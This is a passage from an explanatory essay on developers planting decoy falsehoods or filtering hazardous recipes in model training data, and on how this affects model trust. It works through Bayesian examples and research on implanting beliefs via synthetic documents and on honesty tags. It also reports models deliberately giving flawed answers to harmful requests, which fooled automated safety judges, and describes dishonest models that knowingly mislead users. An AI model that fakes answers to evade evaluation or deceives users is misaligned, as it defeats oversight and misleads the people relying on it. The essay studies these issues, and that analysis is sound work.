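A developer may also keep quiet about a method that would still work if disclosed. A developer that uses a decoy has at least a protective reason to say as little as it can, because even a general notice makes the false recipe less convincing. A developer that has filtered out a recipe lacks that reason, because a general notice wouldn't make the recipe any less secret. If it still tells neither the model nor the public, it needs some other reason for keeping quiet.

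## How does each method affect trust?

If a developer doesn't disclose a decoy for compound K, a later model may read about it in the news, or a user may paste in a genuine paper that contradicts it. The model then has to decide how many other falsehoods its developer may have taught it.

### What can a model conclude from one decoy?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to its developer never planting falsehoods. It assigns 7 per cent to a "narrow" developer, which plants them only on hazardous subjects such as poisons, and 3 per cent to a "broad" one, which plants them wherever they are useful. On ordinary subjects, 10 per cent of the statements a broad developer teaches are false, while the other two kinds of developer plant no falsehoods.

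Before the model learns anything about its own developer, it should expect 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.3 per cent, of the statements on ordinary subjects to be false. Once it discovers the decoy for K, it can rule out a developer that never plants falsehoods. The narrow and broad kinds remain, in a ratio of 7 to 3, so the chance that its developer is broad is now 30 per cent, and the expected share of falsehoods rises tenfold, to 3 per cent.

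For any piece of evidence *e*, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{expected share} = 0.10 \times \frac{0.03\,\Pr(e \mid \text{broad})}{0.90\,\Pr(e \mid \text{never}) + 0.07\,\Pr(e \mid \text{narrow}) + 0.03\,\Pr(e \mid \text{broad})}$$

Evidence changes the figure only if some kinds of developer are more likely to produce it than others. If all three kinds filter out poison recipes, discovering such a filter leaves the figure at 0.3 per cent.

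Now suppose the developer disclosed to the model that it had planted decoys. If a narrow developer would disclose this with probability 0.9 and a broad one with probability 0.1, the chance that the developer is broad is 0.003 / (0.063 + 0.003), or about 4.5 per cent, and the expected share of falsehoods is about 0.45 per cent. If both kinds are equally likely to disclose, the disclosure doesn't help the model tell them apart, and the expected share of falsehoods is 3 per cent again.

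| What the model learns | Chance that the developer is broad (per cent) | Expected share of falsehoods on ordinary subjects (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 3 | 0.3 |
| **Its developer filters, as all three kinds do** | 3 | 0.3 |
| **Its developer planted a decoy about K** | 30 | 3 |
| **The same, and the developer disclosed it (0.9 against 0.1)** | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| **The same, and the developer disclosed it (equal probabilities)** | 30 | 3 |
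| **The same, and the developer kept it quiet (0.9 against 0.1)** | 79 | 7.9 |
| **Its developer planted a falsehood on an ordinary subject** | 100 | 10 |

A narrow developer takes a risk by keeping quiet about the decoy. If the model never finds it, the model's estimate stays at about 0.3 per cent. If the model does find it, the estimate jumps to 7.9 per cent, because the model would expect a broad developer to stay silent. Disclosure gives 0.45 per cent either way. With these numbers, silence produces more distrust on average once the chance of discovery exceeds about 2 per cent.

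In the calculation, a decoy and a flat denial that K can exist affect trust equally, as long as a narrow developer is as likely as a broad one to plant either. Falsehoods that protect nobody damage trust much more, since only a broad developer has a reason to plant them. A decoy's advantage is that the model is less likely to notice it.

Filtering can also reduce trust. A model might discover that its developer had removed the unfavourable reports on a treatment, or had removed text about monitoring to make it think that nobody reads its reasoning. Either discovery would be evidence that the developer is willing to mislead it, so the model should raise its estimate of how likely the developer is to do so, much as it should after discovering a decoy.

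### Why people disagree about disclosure

Whether Marks or Kulveit is right about the virology professor's announcement depends on the two disclosure probabilities in the example. In Marks's version, the announcement reassures the students because a professor who meant to mislead them about everything would probably not have made it. If such a professor would have been just as likely to make it, the students have learned only that their professor plants falsehoods.

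Disclosure works well only if a narrow developer is much more likely to disclose than a broad one. In the example, a narrow developer is nine times as likely to, and the model still ends up slightly more suspicious than it began. The narrow developer would have to be about 14 times as likely to disclose to bring the estimate back to 0.3 per cent.

Pessimists have good reason to doubt that the gap is so wide, because a notice is easy to write. A narrow developer can tell its model that it inserted some false virology textbooks and no other misleading data, but a broad developer can tell its model the same thing. A model can use the notice to tell the two apart only if something makes giving it riskier for the broad developer, such as an outside audit or employees who would expose the lie.

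Optimists can answer that deception about weapons is easy to distinguish from other deception. In the Redwood Research proposal, Finnveden argues that a simple honesty policy could allow some kinds of deception and forbid deception in negotiations, because the two are so different. Such a policy does seem possible to write, but the model still has to work out from the evidence whether its developer follows it.

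### Do models learn which sources to trust?

The example assumes that a model keeps track of who has misled it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple version of this ability.

They took a model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless alias. Other training sentences identified the person behind the alias, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. One tag appeared only on correct identifications and another only on wrong ones, which contradicted the answers about the same alias.

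In a second round, the model trained on identifications of new people. These carried the same two tags, but there were no questions and answers to show which identifications were right. The model then answered questions about the new people better if their identifications had carried the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second round rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

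The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted whether an identification was correct. When the tags predicted nothing, the model ignored them. When they were right 95 per cent of the time, it relied on the tag more than on whether the identification agreed with the questions and answers.

A model could lose trust in its developer in a similar way, by absorbing less from any text that resembles earlier decoys. But reliability in this experiment meant agreement with the rest of the training data, which isn't the same as truth. A developer that planted consistent decoys and filtered out everything that contradicted them would look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories, which could seem well supported just because they are common.

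The model also didn't seem to remember where it had learned each fact. The researchers trained a simple classifier on its activations to detect which tag had accompanied an alias. The classifier did no better than chance with the standard word order, though it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. If a model stores facts without their sources, it can't pick out everything its developer taught it and doubt those facts. Discovering a decoy might then make it more careful about what it learns next without changing its existing beliefs.

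It is also unclear whether a model that distrusts a developer would extend that distrust to a new kind of text. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on identifications with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two rounds of training. They used only toy datasets, so the strength of these effects in ordinary training remains uncertain.

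### Does a respectable source make a falsehood more convincing?

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in synthetic documents. They took the finished documents for their false claims and had a language model revise them in four ways:

- replace the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones;
- replace them with other invented ones that sounded believable;
- remove every affiliation and sign of credibility;
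- replace technical language with everyday language.

The first three revisions did not change how strongly the model believed the claims. Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened belief on some measures, especially when the model had to compare highly technical descriptions of the true and false versions. That revision also made many documents more generic, so the loss of technical authority may not have been the cause.

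This doesn't contradict the experiment with tags. In that experiment, the two sources had different track records because one was repeatedly wrong in the training data. Slocum's documents all supported the same claim, and nothing in the new training data showed any of their sources to be unreliable. Neither experiment covers the case of a developer whose decoys are discovered, where a source that had seemed reliable turns out not to be.

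Even an open warning had little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a line at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. In another version they added a summary of the false parts, and in a third they described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". These warnings weakened belief only in the egregious claims. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the warning and recognised that the contents were false, but training on the documents still changed what they believed.

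Only an instruction to pretend fully prevented the model from believing the claim. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the prompt described the claim as false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed that prompt after training, the model no longer showed any belief in the claim. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened belief but didn't prevent it.

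### Does it help to tell the model about the method?

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether knowing about SDF protects a model from it. They trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's article about the technique, after removing references to the claims they planned to use, and then planted the claims. Separately, they put the article in the prompt of models that already held the false beliefs. Neither approach weakened the beliefs. This fits Marks's report that models told about the method couldn't pick out which of their beliefs it had implanted.

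Models can sometimes identify the subject of the planted claim. They rarely named it when asked once what false information they had recently been trained on, at least when the researchers had used their full method with ordinary web pages mixed in. They often named it when a second model questioned them over four turns, or when someone asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. But they were about as likely to mention the claim when the researchers described the recent training as true, so they had learned what the training was about without concluding that it was false.

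So far, then, models don't reason like the one in the example. If a model learns how its developer can plant falsehoods and still believes the ones it has, it hasn't lost its trust. But that trust is worth little, because it doesn't depend on whether the developer is honest. Disclosure can't do much for such a model either, since the model has no doubts to keep from spreading.

Developers would be unwise to count on this lasting. Slocum and colleagues think developers may train future models to question their own beliefs through reasoning, though they also suggest this may remain a niche skill. A developer can't erase the public record of its decoys, so a more sceptical model may read about them years later.

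No experiment appears to have compared how filtering, decoys and outright falsehoods affect trust. The studies above measure whether a model believes a planted claim, not whether it then believes its developer about something else. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model by each method, then let all the copies read reports of what the developer had done, notifying some of them beforehand. The developer could then make true but surprising statements about an unrelated subject, and the researchers could measure how readily each copy accepted them. Without such a test, claims that decoys will destroy a model's trust, or that disclosure will preserve it, are predictions.

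### A policy meant to be believed

If a notice is so easy to give that it isn't convincing, a developer needs to make a commitment that would be awkward for a dishonest one. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out rules that an AI company could adopt for this purpose. The draft builds on Finnveden's proposal and is explicitly tentative.

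The company would promise not to deceive the model in any text between a pair of reserved markers, called honesty tags, which it could use for statements such as an offer of a deal. Only designated staff could use the tags. In a discussion of the Redwood Research proposal, one reader objected that millions of people would immediately use such a marker to lie. The reply was that companies can strip it from users' input, and Forethought adopts that solution.

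Tags would let a model keep trusting some statements after it stops trusting others. Suppose that a broad developer lies in only 1 per cent of its tagged statements, and that other kinds of developer never lie in theirs. After discovering the decoy for K, the model would assign a 30 per cent chance to its developer being broad, so it should expect 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.3 per cent, of tagged statements to be false. This is the same rate it expected for ordinary statements before it discovered anything.

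Forethought's draft rules for training data permit false statements in pretraining, even between the tags, because the model should be able to read real discussions in which people quote or misuse the tags. Nothing in the draft forbids a decoy about K. But the company must not deliberately tamper with text that contains the tags or give a misleading impression of how well it keeps the policy, for instance by filtering out reports of its own violations. It should also try to include internal records, such as logs, staff messages and code, in the training data where practical.

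In this area, Forethought tolerates some false text and prohibits some filtering, which makes sense if the aim is trust. A model trained on a false statement about a poison can still judge the company correctly, but not if the company has filtered out the unfavourable half of its own record.

Forethought leaves open what to do about beliefs that a company induces by fine-tuning a model or altering its activations. It tentatively suggests using Finnveden's test of whether the company could permissibly have stated the belief, in this case to a version of the model that doesn't know about the policy. It suggests this because a model may be unable to reason normally about an inserted belief, and so can't consider whether the claim came with honesty tags. Slocum's results give this worry some support, since models absorbed claims from documents that carried explicit warnings. A decoy about K would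 probably still pass the test, but a planted belief that the company always keeps its promises could fail if the company used it to make a false offer.

The draft's enforcement measures could make it harder for a broad developer to imitate an honest one. The company would log every authorised use of the tags, publish quarterly compliance reports and protect whistleblowers. Forethought also mentions contracts under which the company would pay a penalty for breaking the policy.

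Forethought also proposes that the company aim to compensate models for harm they suffer by helping it, particularly if it deceived them about their situation. The company would keep the parameters of deployed models and the prompts from deceptive tests so that it could do this later. According to Redwood Research, a model that expects compensation can act roughly as if its developer were being honest, because it won't lose by doing so even if some of the developer's claims are false. Compensation could work for a fake deal, but it's harder to see what a model loses by believing in a wrong third step for K, or what would make up for it.

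All of this depends on the model believing the policy is real. Another reader of Finnveden's proposal argued that an AI can't meaningfully consent to cooperate with its creators because they have so much control over what it knows. In the example, this would mean that a broad developer could forge any evidence a narrow one would produce, so the model could never tell them apart.

Forethought accepts that developers select everything a model sees, but points out that they can't train a useful general-purpose model without giving it a decent understanding of the world. It also thinks that advanced models may be able to distinguish real online discussions of the policy from invented ones. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence for this. Before planting any claims in Llama 3.3 70B, they asked it to rate the realism of their synthetic documents, and it judged those on most subjects to be highly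 synthetic. But it still came to believe such documents when trained on them, so recognising that a document is invented may not stop a model from believing it.

Distrust could also spread to synthetic documents that a developer wants the model to believe. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which spec the documents described. A model that had learned to discount synthetic documents because some were decoys might discount these as well, and the developer would lose a useful way of teaching it. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the results with warnings suggest that it wouldn't happen easily in current models.

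### Can people trust the model's answers?

The nurse who asks whether K could have formed in a warehouse needs to know whether the model's answer is right and, if it isn't, whether anything will alert her. The model's opinion of its developer is irrelevant to her.

A model can fail her in three ways. An ignorant model has no information about K. A model deceived by its developer gives her a false answer that it believes. A dishonest model knows the answer but gives her a different one.

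Users can find it hard to tell whether a model is withholding information or never learned it, because they may get the same unhelpful reply either way. Experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You* say that some models avoid a subject because their training data didn't cover it, and others do so because developers trained them to withhold sensitive information.

Making a model more honest has a different effect in each case. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined "truth serum" that makes a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. Of the methods tested, fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty came closest to this. A perfect serum would make the dishonest model reveal the real third step, but the deceived model would still answer "rapid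 heating" because it believes that answer.

| | Ignorant model | Deceived model | Dishonest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical cause** | Filtering | A decoy or an outright falsehood | The model chooses to give a false answer |
| **What it believes about step three** | Nothing in particular | Rapid heating | Slow cooling |
| **What it answers if it is honest** | "I don't know" | "Rapid heating" | "Slow cooling" |
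| **What would give the user a right answer** | Supplying the missing information | Correcting the belief | Getting the model to say what it believes |

Dishonest answers are already a practical problem. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some leading models, given an explicit choice, preferred to answer harmful requests with deliberately flawed information rather than refuse. All the automated judges they tested saw only the text of these answers and mistook them for genuinely harmful ones, but simple probes of the models' activations could detect the dishonesty.

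That kind of check is less promising for a deceived model. Ordinary truth probes classified most of Slocum's planted claims as true, so the nurse's hospital couldn't rely on one to catch a decoy. Stricter probes did better, but researchers trained them with a list of planted falsehoods that an outsider wouldn't have.

A developer might still prefer a dishonest model to a deceived one, because the developer wouldn't have to deceive the model, and the model could give a toxicologist the right answer. But the model would have to guess who was asking, and it might mistake the nurse's question for a poisoner's. People would also wonder what else it lies about. Panfilov and colleagues report a mildly reassuring result: among the models they could compare, willingness to fake harmful answers had no relationship with how often a model lied on the MASK benchmark. Lying to apparent criminals may therefore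 be a fairly separate habit, but that doesn't help a user whom the model mistakes for a criminal.

A model that lacks the information is the easiest to rely on, provided that its developer has trained it to answer "I don't know" when it should. If it guesses instead, as some filtered models have done, the nurse may notice that its answer changes when she rephrases the question. She loses that clue when a falsehood has been planted well, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time and can defend it, which people normally take as signs of knowledge.

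In Wiegmann and Engelmann's experiment, people expected lying and misleading to have similar consequences for trust, so the public may not care much whether a developer planted a falsehood with a decoy or a flat denial. But the experiment was about acquaintances deceiving one another, not companies whose products people rely on.

Public disclosure helps users, but it reduces their trust more when a company has implanted falsehoods than when it has filtered information out. If a company announces that it removed information about how to prepare certain poisons, a hospital can keep using the model for questions about symptoms and treatment. If the company announces only that some of what the model believes about poisons is false, the hospital has to check every answer about poisons because its staff can't tell which ones are wrong.
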